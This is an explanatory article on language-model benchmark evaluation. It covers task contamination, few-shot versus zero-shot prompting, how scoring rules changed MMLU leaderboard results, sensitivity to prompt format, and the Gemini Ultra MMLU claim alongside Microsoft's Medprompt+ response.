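Dropping the examples removes these problems of choice and order, but leaves open whether the model has already trained on similar tasks. A model can train on thousands of multiple-choice questions and still get a zero-shot score on MMLU, because "zero" counts only the examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use a stricter definition: a test is zero-shot only if neither the prompt nor the training data contains examples of the task. They call the presence of such examples in the training data task contamination, which can occur even if no test questions have leaked.

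They tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. For each model, they separated the datasets released before its training data ended from those released later. This gave 136 pairings of a model with an older dataset and 56 with a newer one. For each pairing, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

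Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The researchers then asked the models to write examples of each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had trained on it. After they excluded these cases, 51 pairings of a model with a newer dataset remained. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

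An obvious objection is that newer datasets might simply be harder. Li and Flanigan removed tasks that were known to be difficult, such as GSM8K, and checked the rest with fine-tuned models, which did equally well on old and new datasets. Other weaknesses remain:

- Half of the 56 newer pairings involve four early models whose training data ended by 2020. Better models had fewer newer datasets left to face. The older datasets did have the advantage when the researchers looked at models individually, though.
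- A capable model may be able to invent a plausible example of a task it has never practised. Excluding models that could do this may have removed the ones most likely to succeed.
- The threshold for significance was 99%, so some real but small successes may not have counted.

The best evidence that GPT-3 had seen examples of the test tasks in training comes from two successive versions of the model. From the earlier version to the later one, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones, whereas a general improvement should have raised both. In another test, models that could reproduce more of Spider, a set of database queries, also scored higher on it, but better models might do both even without having seen Spider in training.

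The study establishes that a zero-shot score, even on questions that nobody has leaked, is not evidence that a model can do a task it has never practised. This doesn't imply that current models fail at unfamiliar tasks, since the models in the study were far weaker. The leading models' results on GSM1k don't settle the matter either, because that benchmark used new questions to test a familiar task.

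### Why developers dropped the examples

Base models need examples in the prompt to show them the form of the answer. Instruction tuning removed that need by training models on many tasks written as requests and replies, which in effect moved the examples into the training data.

Reporting habits changed more slowly. Lambert recalls that his team still used a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts when it trained its Tülu 3 models in summer 2024. In *simple evals*, its public library of evaluation code, OpenAI describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that followed instructions less well. OpenAI preferred zero-shot prompts with chain of thought because they are closer to how people use the models. But its results table still included DROP scores from prompts with three examples, even for its reasoning model o3.

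Experiments support the change, at least in mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested recent open models on GSM8K and the harder MATH. Worked examples initially seemed to help on GSM8K, largely because the evaluation code counted the last number in each reply as the answer, and models without examples often put their answer in a special box and then kept writing. The examples had mainly shown the models where to put the answer. Once the code used the boxed answer instead, the zero-shot prompt matched or beat the few-shot prompts for most models.

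Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX", and in most cases the scores barely fell. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did reason better with examples, so a marking error does not fully explain the early few-shot results.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for three models on GSM8K. Some prompts contained solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and others contained the same kind of problems with solutions the model itself had written.

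| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with GSM8K's solutions | Best with the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, Mistral's mathematics model, lost almost 10 points when the prompt included GSM8K's solutions as examples, but almost nothing when the examples used its own solutions. The problem was therefore probably the style of the examples, not their presence. Mistral had published a score of 77.1%, which a plain zero-shot prompt would have raised by nearly 7 points.

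The evidence for the other two models is less clear. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with GSM8K's solutions, but their table includes a score of 87.6%, which is only 1 point, or about one standard error, below the zero-shot score. Llama, which often answered before reasoning, did better with examples than with the question alone, but a single sentence asking it to think step by step helped just as much.

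A new prompting method can also seem more impressive than it is when its inventors compare it with a weak few-shot prompt that lowers the model's score.

### When examples lower a reasoning model's score

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, can lose accuracy even when given better examples than GSM8K's short solutions. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues gave five small open models examples of reasoning by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 on closely related problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

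AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than 3 points and the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. But every model's score fell on both tests, and adding more examples made it fall further. Wang and colleagues also report that DeepSeek avoids examples when it evaluates its reasoning models, for fear of lowering their scores.

They suggest two causes. A model may copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, or it may fail to adapt a useful method. In one case, the new problem banned choosing three chairs in a row, but the worked example dealt with pairs, and the model wrongly banned choosing any two neighbouring chairs. The illustration of copying is less convincing, because the researchers fault a model for correctly concluding that, in an eight-digit number made from the digits 1 to 8 and divisible by 22, alternate digits add up to 18.

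Examples can still help a model when they aren't in the prompt it uses to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare an example with the new problem, extract the general method and then solve the problem using only that method. Its AIME score rose from 34% to 48%.

Two papers from 2026 also report drops in accuracy, though of very different sizes. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about everyday situations with altered rules, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples. In one setting in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training set cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, partly because of length. Short, high-quality examples helped, but even perfectly matched ones lowered accuracy once they took up too much of the prompt.

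Examples still help with some tasks, even for reasoning models. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's score for sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of satisfaction rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. GPT-4o gained 21 points from 16 examples on questions about images of materials in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), but Qwen2.5-VL-32B got worse. Examples may help more with such tasks than with mathematics because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while the line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention that a model has to learn from examples. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the effect also varied with the model's ability. Weaker models gained up to 29 points from examples, most strong ones hardly changed, and Claude 3 Opus lost 7.

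For mathematics and multiple-choice tests, zero-shot is usually the fairer setting for a current model, but somebody still has to write the prompt and can tune it. According to Lambert, modern test suites may have a separate prompt for each benchmark, tuned for formatting and other details. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, is an extreme case. It had a high zero-shot score on the image benchmark ImageNet, but Perez and colleagues found from its code that OpenAI had tuned the prompts and category names using ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. OpenAI put the gain from the prompts alone at 5%.

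## MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard: three ways of scoring the same answers

In 2023 the language model LLaMA-65B had two different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its developer, Meta, had published 63.4%, while the Open LLM Leaderboard listed 48.8%. Both tests used the same four-option questions and put five solved examples in the prompt. Most of the gap came from how the evaluation code decided which option the model had chosen.

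### One question under three rules

The higher score comes from *LLaMA*, the paper by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues that introduced the model. The lower one comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked models that anyone can download. After users asked about the gap, the company investigated and published its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

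Meta had adapted the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released with MMLU. The leaderboard ran the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Hugging Face compared both with HELM, a program from Stanford University. Each has its own way of marking an answer:

- **Original MMLU code:** takes the most likely of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's choice.
- **HELM:** lets the model write, and gives credit only if it writes the right letter.
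- **Harness (January 2023 version):** compares the probabilities of the four full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model's most likely next word is "The", at 30%, because it is about to write a sentence, and the letters have the made-up probabilities below. Suppose also that every token (a word or part of a word) in the text after each letter has a probability of 90%. The probability of a full answer is then the letter's probability multiplied by 0.9 once for each token after it.

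| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens after the letter | Probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 25% | 10 | 8.7% |
| B | 10% | 7 | 4.8% |
| C | 15% | 4 | 9.8% |
| D | 5% | 8 | 2.2% |

The original code marks the model right, because A is the most likely of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the model writes "The". The Harness also marks it wrong, because C is the most likely full answer.

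C wins under the Harness only because it is short. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so this rule favours short answers. (Hugging Face and Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, describe the bias as favouring long answers, but the formula gives the opposite.) A common correction is to average the log-probabilities over the n tokens of an answer:

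score = (1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

This gives −0.22 for A and −0.46 for C, so the model would be right again. Models split text into tokens differently, so some programs divide by the number of characters instead. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also tried dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question. On MMLU, this worked best for 8 of their 15 models, and dividing by characters worked best for the other 7. Always dividing by characters lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average.

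### How the ranking changed

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. These are six of them:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

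LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and by 6.6 with HELM, but trails it by 3.9 with the Harness. The standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the reversal. The eight models' scores are also closer together with the Harness, spanning 19 points compared with 38 with the original code.

Scores from the original code and HELM differ by at most 2.4 points on every model. With identical prompts, a model could never score higher under HELM, because a letter that is the most likely of all next words is also the most likely of the four letters. Yet Falcon-40B scores 1.3 points higher under HELM, probably because the prompts differed in small ways, such as whether "Question:" came before each question. The order of the examples may also have differed.

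The Harness also used a slightly different prompt, but a later experiment by Biderman and colleagues, who develop the Harness, shows that the scoring rule alone has a large effect. They used the same MMLU prompt throughout, without solved examples, and changed only whether the code compared letters or answer texts. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with texts, while Falcon-7B scored 25.4% with letters and 29.1% with texts. They describe the old Harness rule as using the answer text without its letter, which differs from Hugging Face's account.

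Falcon-7B does about as well as guessing when scored on letters. A weak model may fail to connect a letter with its option and still find the right text slightly more likely than the wrong ones. A stronger model can use the letters, and probably loses points under the answer-text rule because the length and wording of the answers affect its score. Biderman and colleagues note that Falcon's developers used the answer-text rule when they released their models. The rule helped them, but it was also the default in a widely used program, so using it is not evidence that they meant to inflate their results.

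Hugging Face considered using the program with the highest average score, to show as much of the models' ability as possible. It identified that program as the original code, but in its own table HELM is slightly ahead, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four answer letters helps weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply. EleutherAI's contributors eventually changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard.

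Meta had followed the benchmark's own method, and the leaderboard had treated all models alike. The error was to compare scores from different programs. Gu and colleagues found the same problem with the science test ARC-Challenge. On the leaderboard, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta's own figures were 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of the answers and Meta scored their letters.

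### Stanford's re-run of 25 models

In 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested whether published MMLU scores would hold up under a standard prompt. They gave 25 models the same five examples per subject, and required each model to write the right letter, because many companies no longer let outsiders see probabilities. They used all 57 subjects. (Another Stanford leaderboard, HELM Lite, also reports MMLU but tests only five subjects, so the two sets of scores often differ.)

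Eighteen models came within 2 points of their published scores. The other seven all scored lower than their developers had reported:

| Model | Published | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4% | 68.8% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0% | 75.9% | −3.1 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
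| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |

Mistral 7B is the only one of the seven models that people can download. The eight closed models in the study scored on average 3.1 points below their published figures, while 13 of the 17 open ones scored slightly above theirs.

This does not show that the developers of the closed models exaggerated. Mai and Liang point out that OpenAI and Google had tested private versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which may have differed from the versions outsiders could use. Many developers also described their prompts too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them.

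The standard prompt also caused problems for the Claude models. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that was not laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but answered in full sentences, which would have lowered its score even when its answers were correct. Mai and Liang therefore changed the layout for Claude 2 and added an instruction for Claude 3 to reply with a single letter. They attribute Claude 3's full-sentence answers to its training to follow instructions, which interfered with copying the pattern in the examples.

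Differences of this size can change a ranking. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, by 0.9 points in the published figures but trailed it by 4.3 in the re-run. Outside testers don't always agree with each other. Google published 71.8% for Gemini Pro and HELM measured 70.0%, but an earlier outside test had found 65.2%.

### Colons, capitals and line breaks

Even a standard prompt contains arbitrary choices. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning, such as changes to punctuation, spacing or capitalization. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and kept the solved examples and their order fixed. For each task, they tried ten random formats and measured the spread, the best format's accuracy minus the worst's.

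The median spread was 7.5 points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons probably led the model to repeat a wrong answer. In another, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

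Part of a typical spread is chance, because the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten scores. On 1,000 questions, ten equally good formats with 70% accuracy would differ by about 4.5 points from best to worst if their errors were independent. The actual gap due to chance would be smaller, since every format is tested on the same questions. Chance therefore can't explain the largest spreads, but it makes the median spread less striking.

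The best format also varied from model to model. Sclar and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions still had large spreads. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

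Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt, when the code compared the probabilities of the options. When the model instead wrote its answer and another model judged whether it matched the right one, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

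A model used as a judge can make mistakes. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation: the best automatic tools for telling whether two answers mean the same thing are the models researchers want to test. Hua and colleagues have two good replies, that a second judge gave almost identical scores and that human markers largely agreed with the judge. A judge is also not always necessary. On the mathematics test MATH, code that recognised different ways of writing the same expression gave results about as steady as the judge's.

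But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Someone who asks a single question doesn't get the benefit of that averaging. The human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and on GPQA Diamond, the hard science test, only 52% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that researchers cannot yet explain why prompts with the same meaning can produce completely different outputs.

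### Does wording still matter?

Reasoning models seem less sensitive to the wording of simple tests. In 2025, Epoch AI compared how four public evaluation programs run GPQA Diamond. One prompt asks the model to think step by step, another specifies the format of the last line, and a third asks only for the final letter. The programs also differ in default temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

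Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at a high level of reasoning with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when the program stayed the same.

A rough calculation supports this. At 77%, the standard error is 3.0 points. The rule of thumb for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference, which is the same as the gap between the best and worst settings. Since 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, the gap would have to be even larger to be evidence of a real difference. So the experiment provides no evidence that wording affected gpt-oss, and an effect as large as those on older models is very unlikely. But the experiment is too small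 to rule out an effect of 3 or 4 points, which is enough to change the order of models in a launch table.

The same prompt can also produce different results when different companies host an open model. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and one ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after several tries, so a low score could reflect an overloaded server.

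### One prompt for all, or the best for each

Biderman and colleagues recommend giving every model the same prompts unless there is a good reason not to. They also oppose tuning a prompt to one model. If each developer searches for its own best prompt, the scores partly measure how hard each developer searched.

The opposing argument is that a uniform prompt can treat models unequally. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with a fixed HELM prompt that does not ask for reasoning. They compared it with four other prompting methods, including two that automatically search for good examples or instructions. Using each model's best prompt raised accuracy by 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

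The clearest case is MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on a patient's notes. With the fixed prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, while Claude mostly did not do so with the fixed prompt.

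Almost all the average gain came from asking models to reason, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The automatic searches brought it only to 66.3%. Some of the ranking changes may be due to chance. On the MMLU-Pro exam, o3-mini's 0.8-point lead became a 2.2-point deficit, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test itself, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. Their results strongly support letting every model reason, but give little reason to search for the perfect wording.

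Gu and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, propose a compromise for base models. Their standard fixes the layout and the five examples, but tests each model both with lettered options and by scoring the text of each answer, and keeps the higher score. Mistral-7B scores 78.6% on ARC-Challenge this way, compared with 55 to 60% in three other sources. The institute's model report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), follows this standard. Sclar and colleagues prefer a range of scores across plausible formats, but accept that one format is enough for someone building a product around it.

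The fairest way to compare models by their best prompts is to give each model the same amount of prompt search, using questions outside the test. The automatic searches in the Stanford study worked this way. A table does not meet this standard if the developer gives its own model a special prompt and its rivals the ordinary one. Mai and Liang give Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 as an example.

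## Gemini Ultra and MMLU: a 90% score and its prompting method

In December 2023 Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 (86.4%) and human experts (an estimated 89.8%). Google had tested Gemini with a method that draws on 32 reasoned answers to each question, while GPT-4's score came from an ordinary five-shot prompt. GPT-4 leads by almost 3 points when both models use the five-shot prompt, and Gemini leads by a similar margin when both use Google's method.

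### A record for an unreleased model

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Gemini Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". Pichai is Google's chief executive, and Hassabis heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They credited a "new benchmark approach" that lets Gemini think more carefully before answering difficult questions, but left the details to a technical report.

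Outsiders could not test the claim because Google had not yet released Ultra. Google put a smaller model, Gemini Pro, into its chatbot Bard that day, but it was still running safety checks on Ultra. It planned to train Ultra further before releasing it early in 2024, so the released model would differ somewhat from the announced one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* suggests that Google didn't wait because OpenAI had put it under pressure to show something soon. The article also criticises a popular demonstration video that was staged to look like a live conversation with Gemini. After that, people were quicker to suspect that the MMLU comparison was misleading.

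### Where the figure for human experts comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score from the real exams behind many of MMLU's questions, rather than by giving MMLU to experts. For each exam with available data, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. For the rest, they made "an educated guess". People without special knowledge, recruited online, took the test itself and scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

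The human estimate is therefore closer to the score of a committee, with a top candidate for each subject, than to one person's score. Gemini scored 0.24 points higher than the estimate, a difference of about 34 of the 14,079 test questions. The standard error of Gemini's score is 0.25 points, so the lead could be due to chance even if the human figure were exact. The human figure is also based partly on guesses, so it is not accurate to a quarter of a point.

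The human figure may also be too high for a fair comparison. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, cite an audit that found errors in more than 9% of MMLU questions. The 89.8% comes from the original exams, which probably had fewer errors. Experts might therefore score lower on MMLU itself, which would make Gemini's lead larger than Google claimed.

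### How uncertainty-routed chain of thought works

Google calls its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question:

1. The model answers 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The evaluation code finds the most common answer and the share of the 32 attempts that gave it.
3. If that share is above a threshold, the code marks the most common answer.
4. If not, the code ignores all 32 attempts and marks the answer the model finds most likely without any reasoning. Google calls this the greedy answer.

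Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 attempts give C, agreement is 75% and C is the final answer. If 14 give A, 12 give B and 6 give D, agreement is only 44%, so the routed method uses the greedy answer, which might be B. An ordinary majority vote would give A.

Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's 1,540 validation questions. Hendrycks and colleagues provided these questions, which are separate from the test questions, for this kind of choice. Tuning one number on them should hardly inflate the test score.

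The idea behind the method is that reasoning can do more harm than good when a model keeps reaching different answers. Some evidence supports using agreement as a signal. When Hoshino and colleagues had GPT-4o answer MMLU questions 20 times each, agreement had a correlation of 0.42 with correctness. But low agreement only suggests that the most common answer may be wrong, not that the greedy answer is right. Researchers were still studying such signals in 2025. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues hoped to save computation by skipping reasoning when a model doesn't need it.

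### The comparison under four methods

Google's report has enough figures to compare the two models under four methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 samples | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini by 2.75 |

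The advertised gap of 3.6 points compares Gemini's score in the bottom row with GPT-4's in the top row. There are two ways to split it into a difference between models and a difference between methods:

90.04 − 86.4 = (90.04 − 87.29) + (87.29 − 86.4) = 2.75 + 0.89

90.04 − 86.4 = (83.7 − 86.4) + (90.04 − 83.7) = −2.70 + 6.34

In the first line, both models use the routed method, and Gemini's lead accounts for most of the gap. In the second, both use the five-shot prompt and Gemini is behind, so the change of method accounts for more than the whole gap. Both calculations are correct, so how much of the 3.6-point gap is due to the model depends on the method used to compare them.

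The reversal is too large to be due to luck in the choice of questions. With 14,079 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 0.6 points, and only the 0.2-point gap between the greedy scores is smaller than that. The five-shot comparison is less certain because OpenAI measured GPT-4's 86.4% itself, and Stanford got 82.4% when it later tested the public version.

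Routing helped the two models very differently. GPT-4 gained about 3 points from voting and nothing more from routing. Gemini gained 1 point from voting and another 5 from routing. Those 5 points can only come from questions where agreement was below the threshold, because the two methods give the same answer to all the others:

5 points = share of questions below the threshold × (greedy accuracy − voting accuracy on those questions)

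If a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, Gemini's greedy answers to them must have been right 25 percentage points more often than its voted answers. This suggests that reasoning often changed Gemini's correct first answer to a wrong one, and that routing mostly compensated for a weakness GPT-4 didn't have.

Outside tests of Gemini Pro loosely fit this explanation. Google reported 71.8% with the five-shot prompt and 79.1% with the routed method over 8 samples. According to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured 64.1% with the five-shot prompt and 60.6% with chain of thought. Their chain-of-thought prompt was probably not the routed method, so reasoning without routing to correct for it may have lowered Gemini Pro's score. But Google's safety filters blocked some answers, which the researchers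 counted as wrong.

### Google's defence

Google disclosed the five-shot result. It printed both settings in the main results table of its report and compared the methods in an appendix. On its product page for Gemini, Google labels GPT-4's score "5-shot" and "reported", and notes in a footnote that the earlier models "use different prompting techniques". The footnote appears in a version of the page from after the launch of Gemini 1.5, the next model. Comparing a new score with the best published one is also a common way to announce a record.

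According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied to critics that the report contains a like-for-like comparison and that Gemini wins it. Google even set a separate threshold for GPT-4, which is more than most developers do for a rival's model.

This is a good defence of the report but a weaker defence of the launch chart. Google already had GPT-4's score of 87.3% with the routed method, and could have used it in the chart while still claiming a lead of almost 3 points. Instead it used GPT-4's lower score, which made the lead look a third larger. The Decoder called the launch messaging "somewhat misleading", which seems fair.

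The claim about human experts also depends on the routed method. With any of the other three, Gemini scores about 5 or 6 points below the human figure. Gizmodo quotes Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind vice-president, making the claim to the press without mentioning the method.

Even the like-for-like comparison may favour Gemini somewhat. Each model had its own tuned threshold, but Google designed the method while developing Gemini. Nobody had yet searched for a method that suited GPT-4 equally well, though Microsoft did so within a week.

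### Would a user get 90%?

People don't normally use a model this way. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets one reply, while the routed method needs 32 long answers to each question and sometimes another short one. It also needs a fixed list of options, so that the code can count votes, and a set of similar questions with known answers for choosing the threshold.

The five-shot prompt is no more natural, since few people type five solved exam questions before their own. A single reasoned answer to a plain question would be closer to ordinary use, but none of the four methods tests that. Gemini Ultra would probably have scored about 85% or less that way, because even a vote over 32 such answers reached only 85.0%.

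Later measurements on GPT-4o show how much the extra answers can add. Hoshino and colleagues tested it on MMLU without solved examples:

| Method | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.3% |
| One reasoned answer | 87.9% |
| Vote over 5 reasoned answers | 88.6% |
| Vote over 20 reasoned answers | 88.9% |

A single answer with reasoning accounts for 4.6 of the 5.7 points gained. The other 19 answers add about 1 point and make the test take roughly 20 times as much computation. The 5.7-point gain, for one unchanged model, is larger than the gap Google advertised between two different models.

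A score from an expensive method can still be useful. A hospital or law firm might pay for 32 answers if that prevented enough mistakes, and a researcher may want to know the most a model can do. But most readers of the launch chart probably thought the 90% described the product they would soon use.

### Microsoft's reply

On December 12, six days after the announcement, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, reported in *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra. It wrote that the work, which covered several benchmarks, had taken "just a couple of days".

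The method built on Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, had developed for medical exams before Gemini came out. Medprompt has three parts:

- **Chosen examples:** For each test question, a program searches a training set for the most similar questions and puts them in the prompt as solved examples.
- **Self-written reasoning:** GPT-4 writes the worked solutions for these examples, so no medical expert has to.
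- **Shuffled options:** GPT-4 answers several times with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. This reduces the effect of any preference for a particular letter.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, by 9 points to just over 90%. Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark, unseen until the end, to avoid tuning their prompts to the test. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, which is good evidence that the gain was real.

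On the whole of MMLU, Medprompt scored 89.1% with 5 answers per question and 89.56% with 20, both below Gemini's score. Microsoft then created Medprompt+, which it described in *promptbase*, its public collection of prompts and code. Medprompt+ adds ten prompts that ask for an answer without reasoning. It also prompts GPT-4 to classify whether each question requires a scratch pad. The reasoned answers count double if the output is yes and half if it is no.

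Here is a simplified example in which each reply is one vote. Of 20 reasoned answers, 12 choose A and 8 choose B. Of 10 direct answers, 2 choose A and 8 choose B. If GPT-4 says the question needs a scratch pad, A wins by 26 votes to 24. If it says no, B wins by 12 to 8. The same 30 replies can therefore produce either answer. (The real version also used the model's probabilities for the answers.)

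Microsoft's method is similar to Google's, as Microsoft acknowledged. Both combine reasoned and direct answers. Google chooses between them based on how much the reasoned answers agree, while Microsoft asks the model about the test question. Microsoft labels its result with the number 31, apparently for 20 reasoned answers, 10 direct ones and the query about the scratch pad.

A lead of 0.06 points is about eight questions, far too few to show that GPT-4 was better. The lead may also come partly from tuning on the test. Microsoft added the direct prompts after noticing that Medprompt did poorly on certain MMLU topics, and this change raised the score by 0.54 points, nine times the final lead. Neither Microsoft's post nor *promptbase* describes a held-out set of MMLU questions like the one in the medical study.

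Microsoft's result is better evidence about the prompting method than about the models. GPT-4's score rose from 86.4% to 90.1%, a gain as large as the lead Google had advertised. Some of that gain may come from a newer model, though. Microsoft's chart gives 86.4% as the five-shot score of GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version, but OpenAI had published the same figure for an earlier version.

The rest of Microsoft's comparison was more damaging to Gemini. On five other benchmarks, Gemini leads GPT-4 in Google's table and trails it in Microsoft's:

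| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4, Google's table | GPT-4, Microsoft's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 53.2% | 52.9% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 83.6% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| DROP | 82.4 | 80.9 | 83.7 |

Microsoft used plain zero-shot prompts for GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. On HumanEval, a programming test, Google and Microsoft both reported zero-shot scores for GPT-4, but the scores differ by more than 20 points. Google used the figure OpenAI had published, while Microsoft probably tested the newer version of GPT-4. On MATH, Google ran its own test of GPT-4 with four solved examples in the prompt, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the 15-point gap between its score and Microsoft's.

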